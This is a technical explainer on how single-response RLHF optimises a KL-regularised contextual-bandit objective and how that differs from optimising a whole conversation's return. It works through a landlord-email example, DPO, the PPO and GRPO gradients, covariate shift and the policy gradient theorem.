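# Single-turn reward optimisation as a contextual bandit, and how it differs from optimising a whole conversation

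## Responses, conversations and the terms needed to compare them

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers have applied it to language models since about 2019, and it is now a standard part of turning a text predictor into an assistant. In its simplest form, the model reads a piece of text from a fixed collection and writes one reply, and the task ends when that reply is scored. This is called a contextual bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine that pays out at most once per pull. In a conversation, each reply also affects what the other person writes next, so training replies one at a time can favour different behaviour from training whole conversations.

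Suppose a user writes, "Draft an email to my landlord about the deposit." The user may have moved out and want the money back, or may be moving in and need more time to pay. The assistant can guess and write a full email at once, which will be useless if the guess is wrong, or it can ask which situation applies. Someone who judged only that one message might well rate the question below a polished draft, because most of the question's value lies in the email the assistant can write once the user has answered.

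The language model is the *policy*, a rule that assigns each context a probability distribution over responses. The *context* is everything the model receives before responding, including earlier turns. A *response* is one complete message and counts as a single action, even if it contains thousands of tokens, the word fragments a model generates. A *reward model* is a learned function that scores a response in its context. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole interaction, with a reward one turn later multiplied by the *discount factor*, γ, a reward two turns later by γ², and so on. With γ close to 1, the return from asking about the deposit includes credit for the better email the assistant goes on to write. At γ = 0, the return includes only the current turn's reward, which is the score for the question itself.

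The literature also uses a discount factor within a single response, which can be confused with discounting across turns. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that implementations of single-response training usually set γ to 1. The steps there are tokens, so each token gets full credit for the finished message's score. Because this training includes no later turns, the same procedure has γ = 0 when the steps are counted as turns.

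### Scores from comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a good email to a landlord, so developers usually learn the score from people's choices. A person sees two responses to the same context and marks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the general name for training with scores learned this way.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e^r, with r free to take any value, the strengths drop out and only a difference of scores remains. For two responses a and b in a context x:

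P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 0.73, and a lead of two about 0.88. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). In practice, r is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number.

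The comparisons do not fully determine the scores. Lambert points out that adding a constant to every score changes no probability. Because the two responses in a comparison share a context, the constant cancels even if it differs between contexts. This does not affect which response is best in a given context. But a return adds up scores from different contexts, so when the first response helps decide which context comes second, the constants can change which first response gives the highest return. Comparisons within contexts cannot show whether a score of 3 in one context is worth the same as a score of 3 in another.

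A judge who compares a draft email with a clarifying question sees neither the user's answer to the question nor the email that would follow. How much credit the judge gives the question for that answer and email depends on how far ahead the judge happens to think.

### The bandit and the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of a problem in which actions have consequences beyond their immediate reward. In an MDP, the context is called the *state*. An MDP differs from a contextual bandit in the following ways.

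| | Contextual bandit | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws the context | A fixed source, such as a dataset of prompts, whatever the policy does | A fixed source draws the opening; after that, the policy's responses and the user's reactions produce each new context |
| What the response changes | Its own reward | Its own reward and the context that comes next |
| When the episode ends | After one response | After the last turn of the interaction |

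*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes conversation in these terms. The user's first message is drawn from a fixed distribution. The policy responds, and the user's second message is then drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the first message and the response. The state at any turn is the transcript so far, including the user's latest message. This satisfies the "Markov" condition, that the next state depends only on the present state and action, more or less by construction, because the transcript contains everything that has been said. But the user may know things that are not in the transcript, such as which flat the email concerns in the deposit example. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, puts such information in a separate hidden state that covers the user's goals and the progress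 of the task. If the state is only the transcript, the distribution of the user's reply is an average over all the people who might have typed the same opening.

Gao and colleagues' framework gives a single reward for the whole conversation. They argue that learned reward models give accurate feedback on a conversation but not on each turn. Other designs score every turn and add up the scores, and the term "return" covers both this sum and the single reward.

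If the conversation has only one turn, the MDP reduces to the bandit. Gao and colleagues obtain single-turn RLHF by setting the number of turns to one, and *Turn-PPO* (2025) and *AgentRL* (2025), two papers on training models that act over many steps, make the same reduction. So the bandit is a special case of the sequential problem, and the two objectives agree whenever nothing follows the response. *Turn-PPO* also describes a single message as a sequence of token choices, but then argues for treating whole turns as the actions. Here, even a response with fifty pages of reasoning counts as one action, because the model receives no new information from outside while it writes.

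### From InstructGPT to mixed recipes

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in what *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) calls "a bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt". The model responded, the reward model scored the response, and the episode ended. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from small changes in data collection.

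The team first trained GPT-3, an earlier language model, to imitate demonstrations that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. To provide data for the reward model, contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. The team kept all the pairs from one ranking together in training, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one large pool. The reinforcement learning used 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The contractors who did the labelling agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the policy learned to raise a score based on fairly noisy judgments.

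Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to do their best to infer what the user intended, and to skip any input where the task was very unclear. A contractor who saw the deposit request in the landlord example would therefore have guessed its meaning or skipped it, because the user was not there to ask. Only 8.4% of the prompts in the reward-model data were classed as "chat", while the largest category, generating text on request, made up 45.6%. A one-response environment was a reasonable fit for a product used this way.

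By 2025 and 2026, developers were using single-turn training alongside reinforcement learning over many turns, mainly because of the spread of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools and reading the results. A coding agent interacts with a computer. When one of its commands produces an error, that error becomes part of the next context. The score often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the finished program passes its tests, which requires no reward model. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a major way of training such agents, with many methods extending single-turn techniques by giving one reward to a whole trajectory. Giving a single reward at the end makes it harder to work out which step deserved the credit, and the difficulty grows with the number of steps.

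Published recipes now include both single-turn and multi-turn training. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, lists separate stages for reasoning problems, coding and search agents, and general response quality, all on one software framework that handles both kinds of training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar sequence and explains that long software tasks have their own stage because attempts at them are much slower to generate and delay everything else.

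NVIDIA trained specialists for the successor model in parallel. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the agentic specialist learned only from complete tasks in working environments, with up to two hours for each attempt and no single-step exercises. A separate chat specialist learned mainly by RLHF, from scores that compared each of its responses with a fixed response by another company's model. NVIDIA then distilled these and other specialists into one student, so the finished model is a product of both objectives. The student learned to match the specialists' word-by-word probabilities on text that it had written itself.

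These recipes use many-turn training for software, terminals and search, where a machine supplies the next observation quickly and a test can check whether the task succeeded. They still train conversation with people largely by scoring individual responses, partly because live users are slow and cannot be rerun. Researchers have tried using simulated users instead. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a chat assistant on conversations with a language model that plays the user. The reward for each turn is a score from either an outside judge, which sees the history so far, or the simulated user itself. *MIMESIS* (2026) samples groups of complete conversations with a fixed simulator and uses task success as the reward.

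### How a conversation becomes a set of fixed contexts

Single-response training can also use multi-turn data if the conversations are first cut up. Gao and colleagues describe the simplest method, which is to treat everything up to the user's last message as a fixed context and train only the response that comes next. Developers have treated Anthropic's widely used collection of helpful and harmless dialogues this way. Suppose that, in a version of the landlord exchange, the user makes the request, the assistant asks which deposit the user means, the user says it is the one on the old flat, the assistant drafts the email, the user asks for a firmer tone, and the assistant revises it. The revised email is then the only action, and the assistant's earlier messages are part of the context.

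Lambert describes a fuller version, called unrolling, in which a conversation of N turns yields N training examples. Each example has one response to train, with all the earlier turns and none of the later ones as context. The landlord exchange gives three examples, whose contexts are the request alone, the request with the question and its answer, and everything up to and including the complaint about tone.

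Unrolling produces multi-turn data, but the objective is still single-turn. In the example that ends with the user's answer about the old flat, the model learns to use that answer well. But whoever wrote the dataset's assistant turns asked the question that prompted it, and the email's score is never credited to asking that question. In the example that contains only the user's request, a clarifying question is judged by comparing its immediate score with that of a finished draft.

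Tests of language models also often use fixed conversation histories. Li and colleagues distinguish static evaluation, where the histories are fixed in advance, from interactive evaluation, where the model's response changes what it reads next. They class the MT-Bench family of multi-turn benchmarks as largely static. This distinction matters for interpreting a result in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026). Mehta and Chen, working at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, trained one model separately on five datasets. One run, which allowed a single response and no tools, raised the model's score on MultiChallenge, a multi-turn benchmark, from 58.3% to 66.6%. This 8.3-point gain was as large as the gain on the benchmark closest to the training data. Before training, the model tended to answer the latest message but overlook something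 established in an earlier turn, and training made this less common. Single-response training can evidently teach a model to read a long history carefully. However, MultiChallenge replays its conversations, so it doesn't measure whether a model can steer a conversation somewhere better.

Converted datasets usually come with masking, so the model reads the earlier turns but the training loss ignores them. Masking alone does not make training single-turn. *MIMESIS* also leaves the user's messages out of the loss, but it trains the assistant's responses across whole conversations. The difference is who wrote the history. In *MIMESIS*, the assistant being trained wrote its own side, so it learns from *on-policy* contexts, which are produced by its own earlier responses. In a converted dataset, some other model or person wrote that side. The model therefore trains on transcripts that others began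 but has to continue its own in use, a mismatch that Gao and colleagues call covariate shift. For example, an assistant that never asks about the deposit will seldom reach the context in which the user has already explained, however well it has learned to write the email from there.

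## What training on a per-response reward maximises

The contexts in single-response training may be bare requests or histories cut from old conversations. Either way, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))], where x comes from D and y comes from π(·|x).

E stands for an average. D is a fixed distribution of contexts, in practice a dataset that the training program samples at random. For each context x, the policy writes a response y and the reward model gives it the score r(x, y), so the first term is the average score of one response. The second term, weighted by the positive number β, is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this round of training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, call this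 problem a KL-regularised contextual bandit and assume that every context comes independently from the same distribution. The expression does not include a user's reply or a second response.

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single context,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. It is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Because the trained policy's own probabilities weight the sum, acquiring a new habit costs much more than dropping an old one. Suppose the reference policy gives some response once in a thousand times and training raises that to half the time. The divergence is then about 2.8. If training instead removes a response that the reference policy gave half the time, and scales up the others to fill the gap, the divergence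 is only about 0.7.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative divergence into the entropy of the trained policy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, and the average log-probability of its responses under the reference policy. The penalty therefore favours variety and responses that were already likely before training.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives two reasons for including the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from them can get high scores for bad text. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy without the penalty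 would give the top-scoring response every time. They concede that a single best answer may be all anyone wants for a task such as summarising a document, but a policy that spreads probability over several responses also gives a usable measure of its uncertainty.

### The best policy for one context

Take one context x, and suppose that the probabilities of the responses can take any values that add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, works through the maximisation with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for a constraint of this kind. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each response's probability is zero:

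r(x, y) − β · (log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every response, the logarithm must equal r(x, y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave in these probabilities, so there is no other maximum.

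The formula is easier to read as odds. Dividing the probability of response a by that of response b cancels Z(x) and leaves their odds under the reference policy times exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β). A reward one point higher multiplies the odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 0.25. At β = 1, this factor equals the odds that a judge prefers a to b in the Bradley–Terry model, so if the reference policy gave the two responses equally often, the trained policy would choose between them in the same proportion as the judges.

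Suppose the user asks for an email to the landlord about the deposit, and only three responses are possible. The scores below are invented, but the polished draft scores higher than the question, as it might with a judge who rates only that one message.

| Response | Score | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft that guesses the user has moved out | 2 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.965 |
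| Template with blanks to fill in | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.035 |
| Question about which deposit problem the user has | 0 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |

At β = 1 the unnormalised weights are 0.30 · e² ≈ 2.22, 0.60 · e ≈ 1.63 and 0.10, so Z is about 3.95. The average score rises from 1.2 under the reference policy to 1.54 at β = 1 and 1.96 at β = 0.25; the maximum is 2. The question almost disappears because of its low score. If its score had included the value of the better email that might follow, the same formula would have favoured it.

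As β shrinks further, the odds of the draft against either alternative grow without limit, and its probability goes to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those with nonzero probability under the reference policy. The limit is therefore the argmax over these responses, the greedy policy that picks the best-scoring one in each context. If several tie for the top score, they share the probability in the proportions the reference policy gave them. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged.

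For any β above zero, the exact optimum keeps some randomness. Wu and colleagues prove that, if scores lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(1/β) in either direction. This guarantee is very weak when β is small, since at β = 0.02 the factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

The formula also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, and point out that a given model may be unable to represent the resulting posterior. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a very simple model that chooses each token based only on the previous one. Across eight random starting models at β = 0.02, the trained policy produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time on average, but it lost most of its variety. Its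 distance from the ideal target distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.70, while another policy of the same form achieved 0.36. The proof that the exact optimum cannot collapse is correct, but it does not rule out collapse in a model that cannot reach that optimum.

Nobody computes π* directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible message. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), the method that gave the paper its title, gets round the sum by solving the formula for the score:

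r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the context, so it drops out of any comparison between two responses to the same context. DPO can then fit the policy directly to the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It aims at the same per-response optimum as methods that use both.

### What the distribution of contexts does

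Substituting π* back into the objective gives another way to write it:

J(π) = E[β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))], averaged over contexts x from D.

The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is zero in any context where the policy matches π*, and negative elsewhere. If training could adjust the policy separately in every context, the best policy would match π* in each context that D can produce. The best way to answer the deposit request would then be the same whether it made up half the dataset or one example in a million.

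The arbitrary constants in the scores do not change this optimum either, as *Direct Preference Optimization* proves, because they cancel against Z(x).

But a language model has one set of weights for all contexts, and a change that improves one answer can make another worse. Suppose D also contains the request "Write to my landlord for me", which names no subject, and the question scores two points higher than a full draft there. In the deposit context the draft scores two points higher. Suppose also that the model must have the same odds between draft and question in both contexts, and that the reference policy does too. Then only the average scores matter, weighted by each request's share of D. If the shares are equal, the leads cancel and the odds don't change. If the deposit request makes up three quarters of the data, the draft leads by one point on average, and at β = 1 its odds rise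 by a factor of 2.7. A model that could separate the two requests would raise the draft's odds by a factor of 7.4 in the deposit context and lower them by the same factor in the other, whatever the shares. Real models fall somewhere in between, and to the extent that they cannot give the best answers in every context at once, D determines which contexts get worse ones.

Limited training has a similar effect. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, and by then contexts that D rarely produces have contributed to few of the updates.

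Contexts that D never produces do not count towards the objective, so the policy's behaviour in them depends on how training on other contexts changes the shared weights. As an example of this going well, Lambert cites Tülu 3, an openly documented model that kept its other abilities after reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone. This is decent evidence that training need not damage what a model could already do outside D, but much weaker evidence that the model will find the best response in a kind of context it has never trained on, such as one created by its own earlier messages.

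### How training estimates the gradient

To improve the policy step by step, training needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights θ raises the objective fastest. Leave the penalty aside for a moment. In one context the average score is Σ π_θ(y|x) · r(x, y), and only the probabilities depend on θ. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of this sum is Σ π_θ(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x). That is again an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can estimate it by sampling a few and scoring them. D does not depend on θ, so averaging over contexts adds no further term:

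∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with x from D and y from π_θ(·|x).

This is called the score-function gradient, where "score" is the statistical term for ∇log π_θ, not the reward model's output. Each sampled response becomes more likely in proportion to its reward. Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) − β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is enough to include the penalty.

Subtracting a baseline from the score can make the gradient estimate much less noisy. The baseline may depend on the context but not on the response. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so their gradients add up to 0. If the baseline is the policy's average score in that context, the difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response scores than that average. In the landlord example, the reference policy averages 1.2, so the advantages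 are 0.8 for the draft, −0.2 for the template and −1.2 for the question. If the model has one adjustable number (a logit) for each response, the first update changes the logits in the proportions +0.24, −0.12 and −0.12, which are the advantages multiplied by the probabilities. The template's logit falls even though its score is positive, because that score is below the policy's average.

The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit each update. REINFORCE, the simplest, samples a response, subtracts a baseline such as the batch's average score from the response's score, and applies the formula. A variant called RLOO samples several responses to the same context and compares each response's score with the mean score of the others. Leaving a response's own score out of its baseline keeps the estimate unbiased.

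Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the eventual score from the text so far, and uses its predictions as the baseline. PPO usually takes several steps on each batch. The policy has changed slightly by the second step, so PPO weights the samples by the ratio of their new probability to their old one. It also clips this ratio so that, with a typical setting, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving updates from that batch once its probability has risen by 20%.

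Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the value function, which saves the memory a second large network would need. It samples a group of responses to one context, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

That division means GRPO does not follow the gradient above exactly. Suppose a task has a pass-or-fail score and the model makes eight attempts. If one passes, its advantage is about 2.6; if four pass, each has an advantage of 1. Without the division, these would be 0.875 and 0.5, a smaller gap. Lambert notes that dividing gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the attempts agree. In effect, the algorithm reweights D during training. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the context contributes nothing at that step.

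Standard GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, whereas the formula sums over them. Each token in a failed 1,000-token answer is therefore penalised a tenth as much as each token in a failed 100-token answer. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that spreading credit evenly over tokens is the main reason responses grow longer during this kind of training. Others had attributed the growth to models learning to check and correct themselves.

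Many recent training runs omit the KL penalty, especially for reasoning tasks with automatic checks. Without the penalty (β = 0), the exact optimum is the greedy policy. Clipping still keeps the policy close to the old policy, the one that generated the current batch, so Samineni and colleagues treat the penalty as dispensable. However, the old policy changes during training, so clipping limits how quickly the policy drifts from the reference policy without limiting the total distance.

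All these methods draw their contexts from D. People often call them "on-policy", but the term applies only to the responses, which the current policy or a very recent copy generates. PPO's ratio corrects for responses generated by a slightly older policy. There is no similar correction for contexts because, in this objective, the policy does not affect which contexts are drawn.

### Why choosing tokens one at a time does not make training sequential

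Writing a single message token by token is also a Markov decision process, and papers on RLHF often describe it that way. Ordinary single-response training still does not look ahead through a conversation, although this description can give that impression.

In the token-level version, the state is the context plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the next token. *From r to Q* (2024) defines the transition as appending that token to the existing text, so no user or tool adds anything. In the response-level version, the whole message is one action, and *CPGD* (2025) omits the transition for single-turn dialogue because nothing comes after the message.

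| | Token-level | Response-level |
|---|---|---|
| State | Context plus the tokens so far | Context |
| Action | One token | One complete message |
| What the action leads to | The same text, one token longer | The end of the episode |
| Where the learned score arrives | Usually at the last token | On the message as a whole |
| Advantage | May differ from token to token | One number for the message |

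The two versions have the same objective. The probability of a message is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes how common PPO software divides the reward among tokens. Each token's reward includes its share of the penalty, −β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under π and π_ref, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. Without discounting, these rewards sum to r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is the quantity that the response-level objective averages.

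The optimum is the same too. In the token-level problem, the best policy gives token a in state s the probability exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β). Here V*(s) is the best total still obtainable from s, with the penalty included. Q*(s, a) is the token's own reward, plus β · log π_ref(a|s), plus V* of the next state. Each token leads to only one next state, so when the probabilities along a message are multiplied, every V* between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, leaving

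π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / exp(V*(x) / β).

This is the earlier formula with exp(V*(x) / β) replacing Z(x). Single-response training therefore does involve look-ahead, but only to the end of the message, not to anything the user might write afterwards. When the policy chooses between "Dear" and "Which" as the first word of its answer about the deposit, the token-level optimum depends on every message that could begin with either word and on how each would score.

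Samineni and colleagues call this a degenerate MDP, because the tokens only build the bandit's single action. They argue that, with pass-or-fail scores and one advantage spread evenly over all the tokens, GRPO amounts to repeated supervised training on the model's own filtered answers. In their tests on arithmetic and word-problem benchmarks, a version of this supervised training that used both correct and incorrect answers performed about as well as GRPO.

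Zhong and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that the token-level formulation is better. Their argument is about how quickly a policy learns, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Suppose a message has H tokens, each with A possible values, and a learner must find the best message. If it sees only a score for the finished message, it may have to try all A^H possible messages. With a score for every token, it can abandon a bad beginning early. In their example with two possible tokens and three positions, this reduces the number of attempts from eight to at most four. The reduction comes from the extra information in the token scores, so treating each token as an action while still giving a single score at the end would not reduce the number of attempts.

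These token scores come from training a model with DPO and then comparing its probability for each token with the reference policy's. Adding them to PPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of response quality, from 19.5% to 27.0%. The method also matched ordinary PPO with an eighth of the data. It improves training on single responses, but the prompts still come from a fixed dataset and each episode still ends after one response.

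The two versions stop being equivalent when a search result or a user's message enters the text, because the policy's tokens alone no longer determine the next state. The policy can then do better by getting that new text before settling on an answer, as an assistant does when it asks about the deposit first.

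## How the return of a whole conversation differs

Suppose a conversation has T turns. Its opening context x₁ comes from D₁, a fixed distribution of users' first messages. At turn t the policy reads the context x_t and writes y_t, the reward model gives the score r(x_t, y_t), and the user's reply completes the next context, x_{t+1}. The sequential objective is the expected return:

J_seq(π) = E[r(x₁, y₁) + γ · r(x₂, y₂) + … + γ^(T−1) · r(x_T, y_T)].

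A design that gives one reward for the whole conversation fits the same formula, with every score except the last set to zero. Training can also subtract, at each turn, the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but the comparison with the single-turn objective is easier to follow without it.

### The contexts a policy produces

Let d_t^π be the distribution of contexts at turn t when the policy π has conducted the conversation up to that point. At turn 1 it is D₁, whatever the policy. After that, each distribution follows from the one before:

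d_{t+1}^π(x′) = Σ d_t^π(x) · π(y|x) · P(x′|x, y),

where the sum runs over all contexts x and responses y, and P describes how users react. If the policy asks which deposit problem the user has in 10% of conversations, then 10% of its second-turn contexts contain that question and the user's reply to it. If training raises the rate to 90%, so does the share of those contexts.

These distributions give another way to write the sequential objective, which can be set beside the single-turn one:

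J_seq(π) = Σ γ^(t−1) · E[r(x, y)], with x from d_t^π and y from π(·|x);

J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x from D and y from π(·|x).

The return of a whole conversation differs from the single-turn objective in only two ways. It is a discounted sum over turns, and the context at each turn t is drawn from d_t^π, the distribution of contexts at that turn under the policy π, rather than from a fixed distribution D. Training on unrolled conversations replaces every d_t^π with D.

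This replacement causes the covariate shift that Gao and colleagues describe. Suppose 10% of the second-turn contexts in a dataset contain an answered question, and the trained model falls 0.2 points short of the best response in those contexts but does perfectly in the others. Its average shortfall on the dataset is 0.02. If the model asks a question in 90% of conversations, those contexts are nine times as common in use, and its average shortfall rises to 0.18. Gao and colleagues compare this with imitation learning, in which a system trained only on situations an expert encountered can do badly in those its own actions lead to. Theoretical guarantees for policy training usually contain the largest ratio of this kind between context frequencies. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) call it the distribution mismatch coefficient in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. It is infinite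 if the dataset contains no answered questions.

Covariate shift concerns how well a model responds in the contexts it reaches. A separate issue, visible in the gradient, is whether an earlier response gets any credit for leading to a good context.

### The policy gradient theorem

Changing the model's weights θ affects J_seq by changing the responses in each context and, from the second turn on, how often each context occurs. The effect on contexts seems impossible to compute because it depends on how users react, and nobody has a formula for that.

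The policy gradient theorem shows that training can do without one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the theorem to Williams, who proved it in 1992 for interactions that end, and to Sutton and colleagues, who proved the general discounted case. It uses the Q-function, the expected return after giving response y in context x and then following π:

Q_t^π(x, y) = r(x, y) + γ · E[V_{t+1}^π(x′)].

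Here x′ is the context after the user's reply, and V_{t+1}^π(x′) is the expected return from that context onwards. After the last turn V is zero. The theorem, with the single-turn gradient below it for comparison, is:

∇J_seq = Σ γ^(t−1) · E[Q_t^π(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with x from d_t^π and y from π_θ(·|x);

∇J = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with x from D and y from π_θ(·|x).

The proof uses the same step as in the single-turn case. The probability of a whole conversation is the probability of the opening, multiplied by that of the first response, then by that of the user's reaction to it, and so on. Its logarithm is a sum, and only the terms log π_θ(y_t|x_t) contain θ. The terms for users' reactions therefore vanish from the gradient, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, although those reactions still determine which conversations occur. The gradient is then the average of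 the return multiplied by the sum of ∇log π_θ(y_t|x_t) over all turns.

In that expression, the term for the third response multiplies the whole return, including the scores of the first two responses. Those scores were fixed before the policy wrote the third response, so they act as a baseline that does not depend on it, and their contribution averages to zero. Only the rewards from the third turn onwards remain, and their average is the Q-value of the third response, discounted back to the start.

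Sutton, McAllester and colleagues point out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that the formula has no term for the effect of policy changes on the distribution of states. The Q-value already includes this effect, since Q is the sum of r(x, y) and γ · E[V(x′)]. With r alone, the formula gives the gradient of J_seq with the frequencies of all contexts held fixed at their present values. The γ · E[V(x′)] term adds the effect of changing those frequencies. A method that lets the current policy produce the contexts but credits each response only with its own score therefore omits the term that rewards a response for the value of the contexts that follow it.

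As in the single-turn case, training can subtract V_t^π(x) from the Q-value to reduce noise, which again gives an advantage, but one that compares returns instead of immediate scores. The exponential formula for the single-turn optimum also has a counterpart. Gao and colleagues show that if the penalty is for moving away from the current policy, the best update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(Q/β) and rescales. This is one step of improvement and not the sequential optimum, because the Q-values are calculated as if the old policy will conduct the rest of the conversation.

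### Four combinations of contexts and credit

The source of the contexts and the way responses get credit are independent choices, so there are four combinations. Gao and colleagues built a training method for each, partly to compare their own method with simpler ones.

Their name for ordinary single-response RLHF on logged conversations is "last-turn mixed" training.

In "last-turn online" training, the current policy converses with a simulated user and is then trained only on its final response. Since nothing follows that response, its score is also its return. However, the earlier responses get no credit for producing the context that led to it.

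"Multi-turn mixed" training cuts off a logged conversation at a randomly chosen turn. The current policy writes two different responses and continues both conversations with the simulated user to the end. The difference between the two final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two Q-values. A single pair gives a noisy estimate, because the user might have reacted differently, but the noise averages out over many pairs. Restarting from the middle is difficult in many applications of reinforcement learning, such as robotics, but with a language model it only requires feeding in the same transcript twice.

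Gao and colleagues' own method, REFUEL, compares two continuations in the same way, but it also uses the current policy to generate the conversation before they branch.

| | Credit from the response's own score | Credit from the Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Contexts from a dataset** | Ordinary single-response RLHF | Multi-turn mixed training |
| **Contexts from the current policy** | Last-turn online training | REFUEL |

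Outside chat, *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines dataset contexts with immediate credit by training coding models on fragments of logged attempts and rewarding only the next program. *COBALT* contrasts this with methods such as R3 and PrefixRL, which start from partial solutions to reasoning problems but have the model finish the solution before scoring it. Those methods also use dataset contexts, but take credit from the Q-value.

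If a policy can adjust its behaviour separately in every context, the choice of how to assign credit matters more than the choice of contexts to train on. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, use a classical result here: if a new policy has an expected Q-value at least as high as the old policy's in every context, its return is at least as high from every starting point. This holds however often each context occurs. A dataset that covers all the relevant contexts can therefore be enough to find the sequential optimum when credit comes from Q-values. If credit comes from immediate scores instead, no choice of contexts is enough in general, as a two-turn conversation shows.

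### A worked example with two turns

In the earlier example, the assistant can draft the landlord email at once or ask about the deposit first. With new invented scores between 0 and 1, the draft earns 0.6, but it may have the wrong premise, and the best possible second response after it earns 0.5 on average. The question earns only 0.3, but the user's reply allows a second response worth 1.0.

| First response | Score at turn 1 | Best score at turn 2 | Return at γ = 1 |
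|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Question | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The optimal single-turn policy drafts, because drafting has an immediate reward of 0.6 and asking has one of 0.3. The optimal sequential policy asks, and its undiscounted return is 0.2 higher. With discounting, the return is 0.6 + 0.5γ for drafting and 0.3 + γ for asking. Both equal 0.9 at γ = 0.6, so the optimal sequential policy asks only when γ is above 0.6 and drafts when it is below.

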